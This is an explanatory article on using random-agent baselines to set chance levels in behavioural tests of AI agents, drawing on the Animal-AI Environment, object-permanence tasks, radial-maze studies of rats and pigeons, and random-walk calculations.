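# Random-agent baselines for capability claims in behavioural tests

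## Why a behavioural test needs a chance level

A random-agent baseline is the score a program gets on a behavioural test when it acts at random, regardless of what it observes. Researchers who test AI agents (programs that perceive an environment and act in it) use these baselines to find out how much of a success luck alone could have produced, much as psychologists use chance performance in animal experiments. Researchers most need a baseline when a test is supposed to reveal an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as keeping track of something out of sight.

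Object permanence means treating objects as continuing to exist when they are out of sight. In one test of it, an agent stands in a walled arena, at first unable to move. A green ball that carries a reward rolls away from the centre and disappears behind a wall on the left. Once the agent can move, it turns left, goes round the wall and touches the ball. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave tasks of this kind to learning programs and to children aged four to seven. They borrowed the design from an experiment with young chicks.

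An agent that finds a hidden ball may have kept track of it. It may also have wandered until it bumped into the ball, or it may have a habit of turning left, which looks like tracking whenever the ball rolls left (half the time, if the experimenter balances the sides). Less crude rules can also work, such as walking to where it last saw the ball and searching from there, or going behind the largest wall in view. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can do well on some object-permanence tasks with such a rule and no understanding that the ball still exists. The first of these rules is a more debatable example, since it requires at least memory for a place, which the second does not.

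Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not determine which of several explanations is correct. More successes of the same sort do not help if every rival explanation predicts them too. Distinguishing the explanations requires a task on which they predict different results. In some versions of the rolling-ball test, the lights go out while the ball is midway between the two sides, so the place where the agent last saw it does not indicate which side it went to. In another test, the ball drops behind one of three walls of equal width, so the largest-wall rule does not favour any of them.

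Random success is hard to rule out, because any task an agent can pass has some sequence of actions that passes it, and an agent acting at random will sometimes produce one. An experimenter can design the task to make such passes rare, but still has to measure how rare they are.

A capability is a stable property of an agent that explains its success across tasks that demand it. Researchers infer it from behaviour rather than observe it directly. A demand is a feature of a task that makes it harder for an agent lacking the capability, such as how long a reward stays hidden. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it perceives and, in some agents, remembers. Examples include "always turn left" and "pick any action at random".

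*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines object permanence purely by behaviour: an agent has it if it behaves as though objects continue to exist when it cannot perceive them. That definition is workable, but it covers far more situations than any test can sample. For the same study, one team built 30 artificial agents of four types. These included "fraudsters", which lacked object permanence but behaved in sophisticated ways that could pass for it, and "Achilles heel" agents, which had it but were poor at something else. Failure is therefore ambiguous as well as success, because an agent that knows where the ball is may be unable to climb the ramp in front of it.

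### The Animal-AI Environment

The rolling-ball test runs in the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated laboratory with realistic physics. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues presented the first version in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019). The details below are from the version that Voudouris, Slater and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper with the same main title.

The arena is a fenced square of 40 by 40 units, and the agent is one unit across. At each time step, the agent pushes forwards, backwards or not at all, and turns left, right or not at all, which gives nine possible actions. Each turning action rotates it by 6 degrees, so a quarter turn takes fifteen steps. The agent sees the arena in first person, usually as a small image, and cannot see anything behind it or behind an opaque wall. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks, hold the agent still at the start,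 or black out its view for a while.

An episode is one attempt at a task, starting when the agent appears in the arena and lasting at most *t* steps. The agent's reward starts at zero and falls by 1/*t* with every step. Touching a green or yellow ball adds reward, but a green ball also ends the episode, while a yellow one usually doesn't. Touching a red area on the floor, called a death zone, subtracts one point and ends the episode immediately.

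The pass mark is the total reward an agent needs to succeed in an episode. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues set it at the lowest total an agent could finish with after collecting every reward. Suppose the limit is 500 steps and the only reward is a green ball worth 2. An agent that reaches the ball on the last step has lost 1 point for the time taken, so the pass mark is 1. An agent that goes straight to the ball in 200 steps finishes with 1.6 and passes. An agent that wanders into it by chance after 450 steps finishes with 1.1 and also passes. The software logs the agent's position at every step, so researchers can study its route, but the pass rate doesn't include that information.

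Some layouts and all random agents depend on a random number generator, which starts from a number called a random seed. Researchers can repeat a run exactly by reusing its seed, because the same seed produces the same sequence of random choices, and they can use different seeds to get separate runs of the same agent.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) presents 300 tasks with three variants each, 900 in all. Nine of the twelve task categories are modelled directly on animal experiments. The tasks include Y-shaped mazes that offer a choice between two rewards, detours round a barrier, and versions of the string-pulling problems that psychologists use to study tool use. Animal experimenters often force a choice by stopping the trial once the animal has picked an option. The testbed does this with raised platforms that the agent can leave but cannot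 climb back onto.

### Chance in animal experiments

Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, met the underdetermination problem long before there were agents to test. Morgan gave the best-known response in the 1890s, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. His rule, known as Morgan's Canon, is that an observer should not credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. The Canon is advice about interpretation and does not provide a way to tell whether the lower explanation is enough.

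Experimental design can rule out some of the other explanations for success. According to Beyret and colleagues' summary of practice in animal research, a task should require the skill under study and some basic functions that the experimenter can take for granted, such as moving about and wanting food. The experimenter should remove or control everything else that could lead to success, such as a scent trail in a maze. Crosby and colleagues add that the animal must not have learned a sequence of actions that happens to work, so experimenters test one skill in several different set-ups.

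Experimenters cannot assume that an AI agent has basic functions, such as knowing how to get round a wall. They therefore use a control task, which has the same layout as the test task but leaves out the demand being tested. In the control for the rolling-ball task, the ball stays in plain view. An agent that passes the controls but fails the tests can evidently move about and seems to lack object permanence. Failure on both provides very little evidence about how the agent handles hidden objects.

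Nominal chance is one divided by the number of options at the choice point, so it is one quarter in a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Someone who guesses on all 20 questions of such an exam gets 5 right on average, and the binomial formula gives a probability of about 1.4% of getting 10 or more right. The calculation is easy because the rules guarantee that every question involves a choice and that each guess is independent of the last.

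The radial maze has eight arms leading out from a central platform, with food at the end of each. An animal wastes a trip whenever it re-enters an arm it has already emptied. If it picked arms independently at random, its *r*th choice would be a new arm with probability (7/8)^(*r*−1), and its first eight choices would include 5.25 new arms on average. Bond, Cook and Lamb (1981), in *Spatial memory and the performance of rats and pigeons*, found that ten rats averaged 7.55 new arms and six pigeons averaged 6.28. Both species beat chance, which could mean that both remember where they have been.

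But animals leaving a maze arm tend to turn in the same direction by about the same amount, and this alone carries them away from the arms they have just visited. For each animal, Bond and colleagues therefore ran 200 simulated sessions in which a program with no memory drew every turn at random from that animal's own record of turns. On a scale where 0 is independent random choice and 100 is flawless, the real rats scored 80.2 and the simulated rats 27.1. The real pigeons scored 36.5 and the simulated pigeons 23.2, so a turning habit could account for nearly two thirds of the pigeons' apparent memory. Although the real pigeons did slightly better than the simulated ones, Bond and colleagues allow that at worst the birds "might not have been using spatial memory at all".

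"Chance" can mean more than one thing in a simple apparatus. Tille, Newman and Healy (1996), in *New tests for departures from random behavior in spatial memory experiments*, work through a case with food at one of eight sites. An animal that picks sites at random and may return to empty ones needs 8 looks on average, while one that searches at random but never revisits a site needs 4.5. Twenty animals needed an average of 4.45 looks on their first day. This was significantly better than the first kind of random search but indistinguishable from the second, so it gave no evidence that the animals knew where the food was. Six days later they needed an average of 1.25 looks, which was better than both kinds of random search.

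Dale and Innis (1986), in *Interactions between response stereotypy and memory strategies on the eight-arm radial maze*, found the same problem with rats that mostly moved from one arm to the next around the maze. They removed each rat after three choices, rotated the maze 180 degrees in some trials, and counted how many new arms the rat entered in its next five choices. A rat choosing at random would average 2.44. Rats that had gone blind after some experience of the maze scored significantly higher, at 3.16 or 3.33, depending on whether the count was of places in the room or arms of the maze. But their scores did not differ significantly from 3.125, the average for a rat that never repeats an arm within either run of choices but has forgotten the first three by the time it starts again.

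### Why an open arena needs simulation

In *The exact null distribution for radial maze statistics*, Gillett (1994) derived exact formulas for random choice in the radial maze, where earlier workers had relied on computer simulations. This was possible because a session in the maze reduces to a short list of arm numbers.

The chance level for an episode in an open arena has no simple formula. The agent has nine actions to choose from at every step, which makes roughly 10^95 possible sequences in the first 100 steps alone. Whether a sequence passes depends on where the agent bumps into a wall, how it slides off, whether it meets a ramp squarely enough to climb it, and whether it finishes in time. An exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of all the passing sequences, and the only way to identify those is to run them in the physics engine. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues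 write that chance performance in complex experiments "is not easily defined analytically".

A task's chance level is the pass rate of random agents under the same rules, time limit and interface as the tested agent. Some random agents repeat a cycle of moving and turning by random amounts, and others pick randomly from the list of available actions. Researchers can estimate the chance level by running these agents on the task many times and counting the passes. The runs take little enough computer time to make a fairly precise estimate practical: if random agents pass 7% of 1,000 independent episodes, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points.

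Chance level has to be measured, even where a task looks like multiple choice. In the test with three equal walls, each wall closes off an enclosure, or "cup", and the agent has to climb one of three ramps to drop into a cup that it cannot leave again. Nominal chance is one third, but the random agents that Voudouris, Liu and colleagues ran passed only 6.65% of the time, presumably because most of them never got to the top of any ramp. An agent that passed 20% of these tasks would look worse than a guesser by the nominal figure, though it would pass about three times as often as the random agents did.

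### Three separate questions

A claim such as "this agent passed, so it has object permanence" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is how well random agents do on the task by luck. This can be answered without the tested agent, but the answer depends on how the random agents move, just as it depended on revisits in the example from Tille and colleagues.

Another question is whether a particular agent does better than the chance level. The observed episodes are only a sample, and a run of passes may be a fluke, so answering the question requires statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is the probability distribution an analyst gives to an unknown quantity, such as the agent's true pass rate, before seeing the data. An analyst with no idea of the rate might spread the probability evenly between 0 and 100%. The posterior is the distribution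 over the same quantity after taking the data into account. If the agent passes 30 episodes out of 100, the posterior is concentrated around 30%, and its width, often reported as a highest-density interval, shows how much uncertainty remains.

Finally, a comparison with chance cannot show whether the capability explains the difference. Crosby and colleagues wrote a simple agent that adds up the colours on the left and right of its view and steers towards food and away from danger. Although it cannot count, it passed 41.1% of the numerosity tasks, in which an agent has to pick the side with more food. The competition entries that beat it overall averaged 40.7% on the same tasks. More food means more food-coloured pixels, so a colour rule can sometimes pick the right side without counting. Whatever the chance level of these tasks, a score of 41% is therefore no evidence that an entry could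 count, because the colour rule can produce the same score.

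## How random behaviour passes a test

Random agents do well on some tasks and almost never pass others. A test designer can calculate much of the difference in advance from how far away the goal and the hazards are, how straight the agent moves, how many tries it gets and what the experimenter counts as a success. The calculations below assume much simpler worlds than those a physics engine simulates, so they cannot replace running random agents through the actual task. They are useful for spotting tasks where random agents will do well, and for recognising lucky passes in the data afterwards.

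### Distances to the goal and the hazard

Suppose a walker on a line steps forwards or backwards with equal probability. It starts with the goal 3 steps ahead and a hazard, such as one of Animal-AI's death zones, 7 steps behind. The episode ends when the walker reaches either one, and there is no time limit.

Positions are numbered from 0 at the hazard to 10 at the goal, and the walker starts at 7. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that a walker at position *x* reaches the goal first, so *h*(0) = 0 and *h*(10) = 1. From any position in between, the walker moves to *x* − 1 or *x* + 1 with equal probability, so *h*(*x*) is the average of *h*(*x* − 1) and *h*(*x* + 1). Therefore *h* rises by the same amount with each step, which gives *h*(*x*) = *x*/10, and the walker passes with probability 7/10. If the goal is *a* steps ahead and the hazard is *b* steps behind, the probability of passing is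 *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Moving the hazard from 7 steps behind the start to 3 lowers the pass rate from 70% to 50%, and moving it to 27 raises the rate to 90%. The walker is the same in all three cases. If the hazard at 7 steps is replaced with a fence that turns the walker back, the pass rate is 100%, because the walker eventually reaches the goal, after 51 steps on average.

A mild preference for one direction changes the result a lot. Suppose the walker steps forwards 60% of the time. With the original layout, it reaches the goal first with probability 96%. If the designer instead places the goal 3 steps behind and the hazard 7 steps ahead, the probability falls to 28%.

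When an agent passes by this kind of luck, its pass rate varies with the distances. Failures cluster at the hazard, and the agent does better when the hazard is further away. The hazard's position has nothing to do with the capability under test, so an agent that knows where the goal is and steers well should pass about equally often wherever the hazard is, unless it blocks the path. Swapping the sides reveals a directional habit, as in the drop from 96% to 28%.

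### How straight the agent moves

In an open arena, a random agent's chance of passing also depends on how far it gets from its starting point. The usual model is the correlated random walk, in which each step tends to go in roughly the same direction as the last. Bailey and Claridge (2026) note in *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks* that it has become a popular null model for animal movement.

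Suppose a walker takes *n* steps of length *l* and turns by a random angle between steps, with left and right turns equally likely. Let *c* be the average cosine of the turning angles. The cosine is 1 for carrying straight on, 0 for a right-angle turn and −1 for an about-turn. The mean squared displacement, which is the average of the squared straight-line distance between start and finish, is

*l*² [ *n*(1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) − 2*c*(1 − *c*^*n*)/(1 − *c*)² ].

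The formula for movement in a plane dates from the 1950s, and *Mean squared displacement and sinuosity of three-dimensional random search movements* (Benhamou, 2018) shows that it also holds in three dimensions. The squared displacement is a sum over all pairs of steps, and each pair contributes the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A step paired with itself contributes *l*², which gives *nl*² in all. For two different steps that are *k* apart, the average cosine is *c*^*k*, because each turn in between multiplies it by *c*. There are *n* − *k* such pairs, and each counts twice. Adding all these contributions gives the formula.

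With *l* = 1 and *n* = 250, a walker that picks a completely random direction for each step (*c* = 0) has a root mean squared displacement of about 16 units. For *c* = 0.9 it is about 68 units. That path is not especially straight, since an agent that turned 26 degrees left or right at random after every step would have *c* = 0.9. On an open plane, the first walker ends more than 30 units from its start about 3% of the time, and the second about 82% of the time. In Animal-AI's 40-unit arena, the second walker would soon hit the fence, after which the formula no longer applies.

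The two walkers therefore get lucky on different tasks. The first keeps going over the same ground, so it gets several chances at a nearby ball but hardly any at one on the far side. The second can cross the arena, but it may go straight past a ball near the start and never return. A designer who has tried only one kind of walker may wrongly think that a task can't be passed by luck.

The assumption that left and right turns balance is important. A walker that always turns 26 degrees to the left also has *c* = 0.9, but it stays on a circle about 4.5 units across. Varying the step length matters less, at least for persistent walkers. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the 68 units become only 69, although the 16 units become 22.

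To find this mechanism in the data, a researcher can compute the turning angles from the logged positions and plot the pass rate against the distance to the goal. If the walker stays local, its pass rate falls steeply with distance. The researcher should use the full log, because thinning it hides persistence. For the walker with *c* = 0.9, the cosine of the angle between headings ten steps apart averages only 0.35. Bailey and Claridge work out how the distribution of turning angles changes when an analyst keeps only every second, fourth or eighth position, and the path looks less persistent as the gaps widen.

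### Repeated tries

A random agent with a small chance of success on each try can have a large chance of succeeding at least once if it can keep trying. Suppose a ball lies behind a narrow gap, and a random agent that reaches the gap gets through 3% of the time. The probability that it fails 20 independent tries in a row is 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so it gets through at least once in about 46% of episodes. With 10 tries, it succeeds in about 26% of episodes, and with 40, about 70%. Doubling the time limit can therefore raise the score considerably without any change in the agent.

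This assumes that tries are independent. An agent stuck in a corner and pushing the same way isn't getting new tries at the gap. Variation between runs also matters. If half the runs have a 6% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 3%, but only about 35% of episodes end in a pass after 20 tries. In the extreme case, where 3% of runs get through on every try and the rest never do, extra tries add nothing.

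The clearest sign of this mechanism is the timing of the passes. If each try has a 3% chance of success, about 31% of the passes in 20-try episodes come in the first five tries and 20% in the last five. An agent that knows where the ball is should mostly reach it in the first few tries, so extending the episode should add few passes. Early and late passes count the same under the pass mark, but researchers can count approaches in the position log and score only the first, which lowers the chance level from 46% to 3%.

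The same arithmetic applies to whole episodes. If an experimenter runs a task 20 times and counts it as solved when any run passes, a random agent with a 3% chance of passing each run has a 46% chance of being credited with solving the task.

### Visiting every arm of a maze

Some tests, such as the eight-arm radial maze, measure how much of a set the agent covers. An animal that chooses arms at random visits an average of 5.25 different arms in eight choices. The probability that it never chooses a given arm is (7/8)^8, or about 0.344, so it visits that arm at least once with probability 0.656, and eight times 0.656 is 5.25.

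Random choice produces seven or eight different arms in about 7% of sessions, and all eight in only 0.24%. One session with seven arms is therefore weak evidence of memory, but an average of seven over ten sessions would be extremely unlikely by chance. Gillett used exact formulas for the distribution of the number of different arms chosen at random to build a significance test that works for a single animal.

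Real rats soon score above this range. *Hippocampal function* (Olton, Becker and Handelmann, 1980) summarises the original 1976 experiments, in which rats needed about 10 tests to average 7 correct choices out of 8, and about 30 to average 7.9.

How easily an animal can pass by luck depends heavily on the score used. Experimenters often let a session run to 16 choices, and an animal choosing at random would empty all eight arms in about 31% of such sessions. "Cleared the maze" is therefore over a hundred times more likely to happen by luck than "made no errors in eight choices", although both sound like success. The number of choices an animal needs to clear the maze is more informative. With no limit, an animal choosing at random would need 21.7 on average. *Response strategies in the radial arm maze* (Yoerg and Kamil, 1982) reports that trained rats needed between 8.1 and 8.4.

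An animal with a fixed turning habit can score much higher than 5.25. One that always enters the next arm to its left gets a perfect eight without remembering any visits, and so does one that always takes the third arm to its left. Always taking the second arm gives four, and always crossing to the opposite arm gives two. Even an animal that takes the next arm to its left only 90% of the time makes no errors in at least 48% of sessions. A high score does require turning in a consistent direction, because an animal that always entered a neighbouring arm but chose left or right at random would average only 4.4 arms, fewer than if it chose at random among all eight.

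Bond and colleagues simulated each animal as if it had no memory, drawing turns from its own record. Two of their six pigeons searched less efficiently than their own simulations. The team also fitted a model in which an animal remembers a fixed number of arms and chooses at random among the rest. An animal that remembered three arms would average 6.36 different arms in its first eight choices, close to the pigeons' 6.28, and one that remembered six would average 7.5, close to the rats' 7.55. Bond and colleagues treat three arms as an upper limit on the pigeons' memory, because the turning habit already keeps a bird away from the arms it has just left.

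A turning habit is visible in the order of visits. Yoerg and Kamil print the raw sequences for some of their rats, and one rat visited the arms in the order 8-7-6-5-4-3-2-1 in eight consecutive sessions. But a regular order does not prove that memory is absent. When Yoerg and Kamil enlarged the central platform from 34 to 88 centimetres across, moves to a neighbouring arm rose from 36.7% to 62.8%, while accuracy stayed the same. The rats evidently did not need this habit to score well, and may have used it because crossing a larger platform takes more effort.

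Disrupting the habit gives better evidence. Dubreuil, Tixier and colleagues (2003), in *Does the radial arm maze necessarily test spatial memory?*, trained some rats with a confinement of 5 or 10 seconds between choices and others without one. After nine days both groups scored equally well. When the experimenters then confined the rats that had trained without confinement, those rats could no longer do the task. The rats that had trained with confinement still did it correctly when the experimenters removed it. The two groups had been solving the maze differently despite their equal scores. By contrast, Yoerg and Kamil recount an earlier experiment with 17 arms in which a 20-second confinement broke up the rats' turning patterns without harming their accuracy.

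Timing can also help distinguish an animal that is choosing arms from one following a fixed turn. Brown and Cook (1986) reason that finding an unvisited arm gets harder as the food runs out, so an animal that chooses on the central platform should spend longer there as the trial goes on. An animal following a fixed turn has no such reason to slow down. In *Spatial and Temporal Response Patterns on the Eight-Arm Radial Maze*, four of six rats began every trial by entering eight neighbouring arms in order, and all six rarely spent more than a second in the centre between choices. But all six frequently stopped there once they had entered every arm. The pause suggests that they had kept track of something, though a rat going round in order would only have to recognise the arm where it started.

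### Reaching a choice and making the right one

In the three-cup task, the nominal chance rate of one third is too high because a random agent often never enters a cup. If it enters a cup in 20% of episodes and is equally likely to enter any of the three, it passes about 7% of episodes (20% times one third). This is close to the rate that Voudouris, Liu and colleagues measured for their random agents. Among the episodes where the agent enters a cup, its success rate is still 33%.

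Both numbers are chance levels, and they suit different claims. If the claim is that an agent passes the task more often than luck would, the comparison is with 7%. If the claim is that it knows which cup holds the reward, the comparison is with 33%, using only the episodes in which it entered a cup. Here are three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Enters a cup | Right cup, if it enters one | Passes |
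|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 20% | 33% | 7% |
| Good climber that guesses | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| Poor climber that tracks the reward | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The good climber passes more than four times as often as the random agent, but its record contains no evidence that it tracks the reward. The poor climber passes about half as often as the good climber, but it is the only one of the three whose choices depend on where the reward went. The good climber beats the whole-task random baseline because of its climbing ability.

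Looking only at the episodes with a choice shrinks the sample. If an agent enters a cup in 20 episodes out of 100, the analyst has just 20 choices to work with. A chance rate of one third is also only correct if the experimenter puts the reward in each cup equally often. Suppose a random agent enters the middle cup in 14% of episodes and each side cup in 3%. If the reward is in the middle cup half of the time and in each side cup a quarter of the time, 42.5% of the agent's choices are correct. Researchers can check for this by computing the same conditional rate for their random agents instead of assuming one third.

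The distinction also matters when an agent has one relevant ability and lacks another. Olton and colleagues describe a 17-arm maze in which the same eight arms held food at the start of every test and the other nine never did. Rats with damage to the fimbria-fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, soon went back to avoiding the nine unbaited arms. But they kept returning to arms they had already emptied, and their performance on the eight baited arms stayed near chance. An animal choosing at random among all 17 arms would find food in about 3.1 of its first eight choices, on average. An animal that kept to the eight baited arms but forgot every visit would find food in 5.25. A score of five would therefore be well above chance for the whole maze, but slightly below chance for a test of whether the animal remembers which arms it has visited.

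### Lowering the chance level

Designers can make luck less effective, but each way of doing so also makes the task harder for agents that have the capability.

Making choices irreversible is one way to lower the chance that random behaviour passes. If an agent in the three-cup task could leave a wrong cup and try again, three random entries would find the reward 70% of the time, compared with 33% for a single entry. The drawback is that an agent that heads for the right cup but slides into the wrong one fails, and the experimenter never finds out whether it would have corrected itself.

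Adding options also makes a random pass less likely. The grid task that Voudouris, Liu and colleagues used has 4, 8 or 12 holes, so nominal chance is 25%, 12.5% or 8.3%. But options packed closer together are harder to tell apart. Cole and Chappell-Stephenson, in *Exploring the limits of spatial memory in rats, using very large mazes*, tested rats with up to 48 arms and found poor performance whenever the arms were close together, however many there were. With widely spaced arms, performance was excellent with 8 and declined with 16 and again with 24. For an artificial agent, smaller and closer targets also require more precise steering. Extra options barely lower the random score if it is the share of arms visited in as many choices as there are arms, because random choice covers 66% of an 8-arm maze and still 64% of a 48-arm one.

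Shorter time limits and closer hazards both reduce wandering, but they also penalise agents that are slow or clumsy. We can compare the two measures on the line from the start of this section, with the goal 3 steps ahead of the start in every case. The comparison uses the random walker and a clumsy tracker, which always knows where the goal is but steps the wrong way 20% of the time.

| Version of the task | Random walker passes | Clumsy tracker passes |
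|---|---|---|
| Hazard 7 steps behind, no time limit | 70% | over 99.9% |
| Hazard 3 steps behind, no time limit | 50% | 98% |
| Hazard 1 step behind, no time limit | 25% | 75% |
| Hazard 7 steps behind, limit of 9 steps | 34% | 93% |
| Hazard 7 steps behind, limit of 5 steps | 22% | 76% |

Moving the hazard from 3 steps to 1 halves the random walker's pass rate, but the tracker loses almost as many percentage points, so the task separates the two hardly any better. The tracker's extra failures all come from poor steering, but someone who saw only the pass rate might attribute them to a lack of knowledge. The 5-step limit gives the lowest chance level in the table, but the gap between the walkers is wider with 9 steps (59 points against 54), so choosing the version with the lowest chance level would not give the best separation.

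Real agents' steering is unknown in advance, so the designer has to measure it. Control tasks can measure it if they keep the same hazards, time limit and exits as the test. If an agent fails half of the control tasks, the setting is too severe for that agent.

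## Building the random agents

A random agent takes only a few lines of code, so most of the work is in choosing its settings, which determine how far it travels. A careless choice can make the chance level much too low. The researcher writes the movement loop, chooses settings for several versions of it, decides how to combine their results, runs them under the tested agent's conditions, and checks their paths before trusting the pass rate.

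### Two movement loops

A random walker alternates between moving and turning:

```
repeat until the episode ends:
    draw a distance, and move that far
    draw an angle, and turn by it
```

A random-action agent works directly from the list of available actions:

```
repeat until the episode ends:
    draw one of the available actions
    draw a number of steps
    take the action for that many steps
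```

The walker's path is made up of straight lines joined at corners. The random-action agent can push forwards while turning, so its path also contains arcs. In Animal-AI, three of the nine actions involve no push forwards or backwards, so a random-action agent that chooses all nine with equal probability spends a third of its time turning on the spot or doing nothing.

Neither loop uses anything the agent observes. A ready-made agent may do so even if it is called random, so this is worth checking. The changelog of the *Animal-AI Python API* lists a "low-level random agent" based on the Braitenberg model, a design in which sensors drive the motors directly. An agent that steers by its sensors is a heuristic agent, and using it as the baseline could set the chance level too high.

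### Actions and durations

The simplest random-action agent picks a new action each time it has to act, with every action equally likely. Microsoft's *random agent*, a standard baseline from one of the company's machine-learning toolkits, selects its actions uniformly. In Animal-AI, an agent that did this at every step would mostly jitter near its starting point, because it would be as likely to push backwards as forwards and neither push would last.

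A random agent travels further if it holds each action for several steps. In their Animal-AI experiments, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues used an agent that picks one of the nine actions with equal probability and draws the number of steps to hold it from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, clipped to stay positive and rounded to a whole number. About 99% of the durations are between 3 and 7 steps, and a turning action typically rotates the agent by about 30 degrees. They estimate that a random-action agent would have placed 60th of 64 in the original Animal-AI competition, one place above an agent they had trained for 25 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for learning from rewards.

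Their software also lets a researcher favour some actions over others, or make the next action depend on earlier ones. The table shows how much such settings affect the root mean squared distance from the start after 250 steps, calculated for an agent moving at constant speed on an open plane. Distances are in step lengths, so an agent that went straight ahead would score 250.

| Random-action agent | Distance from start |
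|---|---|
| Nine actions, new draw every step | 13 |
| Nine actions, each held for 5 steps | 29 |
| Nine actions, 1 in 5 chance of a new draw at each step | 36 |
| Nine actions, each held for 20 steps | 51 |
| Six actions (none backwards), each held for 5 steps | 76 |

A 1 in 5 chance of a new draw at each step also gives an average duration of 5 steps, but the agent travels farther because about 4% of draws last 15 steps or more. Durations much longer than 20 steps cause other problems, because an agent that pushes forwards and turns left for 60 steps drives in a complete circle. Animal-AI applies forces rather than setting speeds, so very short actions probably have even less effect there than in the table.

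Removing the backward actions has the largest effect. Keeping all nine actions equally likely requires no assumptions about the task and is easy for others to reproduce, but few competent agents spend a third of their time reversing, which is a reason to favour forward movement. If a baseline hardly leaves its starting point, almost any moving agent will beat it, whether or not that agent has the capability being tested.

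Random agents with a left or right bias are also worth including, because real agents have such biases. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* estimated a left-right bias for each of 68 competition entries, on a scale where zero means no preference. The estimate was 1.14 for one entry and −0.78 for another, so the two had opposite biases. Researchers should include biased random agents in mirror-image pairs and report pass rates separately for rewards on the left and on the right. Otherwise a gain on one side can cancel a loss on the other and hide the bias.

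### Distances and angles

The spread of a random walker's turning angles determines how straight its path is. If the angles follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ* (in radians), the average cosine *c* from the previous section is exp(−*σ*²/2). A standard deviation of about 26 degrees gives *c* = 0.9.

Turning also takes time. In Animal-AI, an angle drawn evenly from the full circle takes 15 steps on average. If each move lasts 10 steps, the walker makes only ten moves in 250 steps and spends more of the episode turning than travelling. With a standard deviation of 26 degrees, the average turn takes about 3.5 steps, and the walker makes about 18 moves. A walker with wide turning angles therefore covers less ground because of both the shape of its path and the time it spends turning, so its pass rate depends partly on the time limit.

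Move length matters less, as the previous section showed for persistent walkers, except when some moves are very long. Quanta Magazine's *Random Search Wired Into Animals May Help Them Hunt* (2020) contrasts Brownian motion, where the distances follow a normal distribution, with the Lévy walk, which mixes many short moves with a few very long ones. Some biologists think that Lévy walks are the best strategy for a blind search and that evolution has built them into nervous systems, but others have disputed this for more than two decades. A fence around the arena reduces the difference between the two walks. If the shortest move is 1 unit and the probability of exceeding a length *L* is 1/*L*, a common form of Lévy walk, half of the moves are shorter than 2 units, and one in forty is longer than a 40-unit arena, so the fence cuts it short. A cohort of random agents should probably include one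 such walker, since it searches near the start and still sometimes crosses the arena.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, wanted the best random baseline they could make. Their task was to eat three apples within 900 steps. Two apples lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The baseline is a random walker, although the paper calls it a random-actions agent. It picks left or right, turns that way for a random number of steps, moves forward for a random number, and repeats.

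A random agent rotates further if it keeps turning in one direction for several steps. Each turn in Animal-AI is 6 degrees, so five turns in the same direction rotate the agent by 30 degrees, whereas choosing left or right at random for each turn typically rotates it by about 13.

The baseline agent had two settings, the maximum numbers of consecutive turns and consecutive forward moves. Rahtz and colleagues ran a grid search over both and kept the values with which the agent ate the most apples on average, 5 turns and 20 forward moves. In arenas with a cliff edge, this agent ate about one apple per episode, compared with two for the agent they trained on human feedback.

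This comparison is more informative than most because the two agents move in a similar way. The trained agent repeatedly generated 128 random plans, each with some turning followed by forward movement, and carried out the first half of the plan for which it predicted the most reward. Rahtz and colleagues tried to match the baseline's movements to those plans, but the match is rough because a plan could contain up to 100 turning steps. Much of the difference between one apple and two therefore comes from choosing well among random plans rather than from moving better.

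### Combining several random agents

No single random agent represents luck in general, so Voudouris, Liu and colleagues built five. Three were random walkers that differed in how they drew distances and angles. The other two were random-action agents with different biases and durations, one of them more likely to stay with the same action. Each agent ran every task with five random seeds, and the team pooled the resulting 25 runs per task into a single "Random Agent". The paper does not give the distributions, so rebuilding the cohort requires taking them from the released code.

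Pooling is only one of the options. A researcher can also report each random agent separately, or compare the tested agent with the strongest. The choice can change the verdict, as this invented cohort shows. Suppose each random agent has played enough episodes for its pass rate to be nearly exact:

| Random agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Walker, any turning angle | 1% |
| Walker, moderate turns | 3% |
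| Walker, slight turns | 8% |
| Random-action agent, short durations | 1% |
| Random-action agent, long durations | 2% |
| All five pooled | 3% |

A tested agent passes 18 of 300 episodes, or 6%. When the random agents are reported separately, it beats four of the five but does worse than the strongest, the walker with slight turns, which would be expected to pass 24. A comparison with only their pooled pass rate of 3% would make the tested agent seem better than chance, because an agent with that true rate would do this well less than 1% of the time.

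Pooling supports the claim that the tested agent passes more often than a random agent picked from this cohort. How informative this is depends on which agents the cohort contains. If the researcher had included three more walkers with slight turns, each also passing 8%, the pooled rate would be 4.9%, and the tested agent's 6% would no longer stand out, even though the agent and the task were the same. Pooling makes most sense when the researcher has fixed a varied cohort in advance and wants one reference level for many tested agents, as Voudouris, Liu and colleagues did.

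Beating the strongest random agent supports a more demanding claim, that none of the kinds of random movement in the cohort would do as well. A claim that an agent has a capability should normally meet this standard, because a single kind of random movement that does as well is enough to explain the result by luck. An agent that fails to beat the strongest random agent may still have the capability, since poor steering can also lower its pass rate.

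The strongest random agent should be chosen once and used for every type of task. Suppose one walker passes 8% of the tasks with distant rewards and 1% of those with nearby rewards, while another passes 1% and 9%. Taking the better figure for each type gives an average of 8.5%, but neither walker averages more than 5%. To reach 8.5%, a random agent would need information about which type of task it was in.

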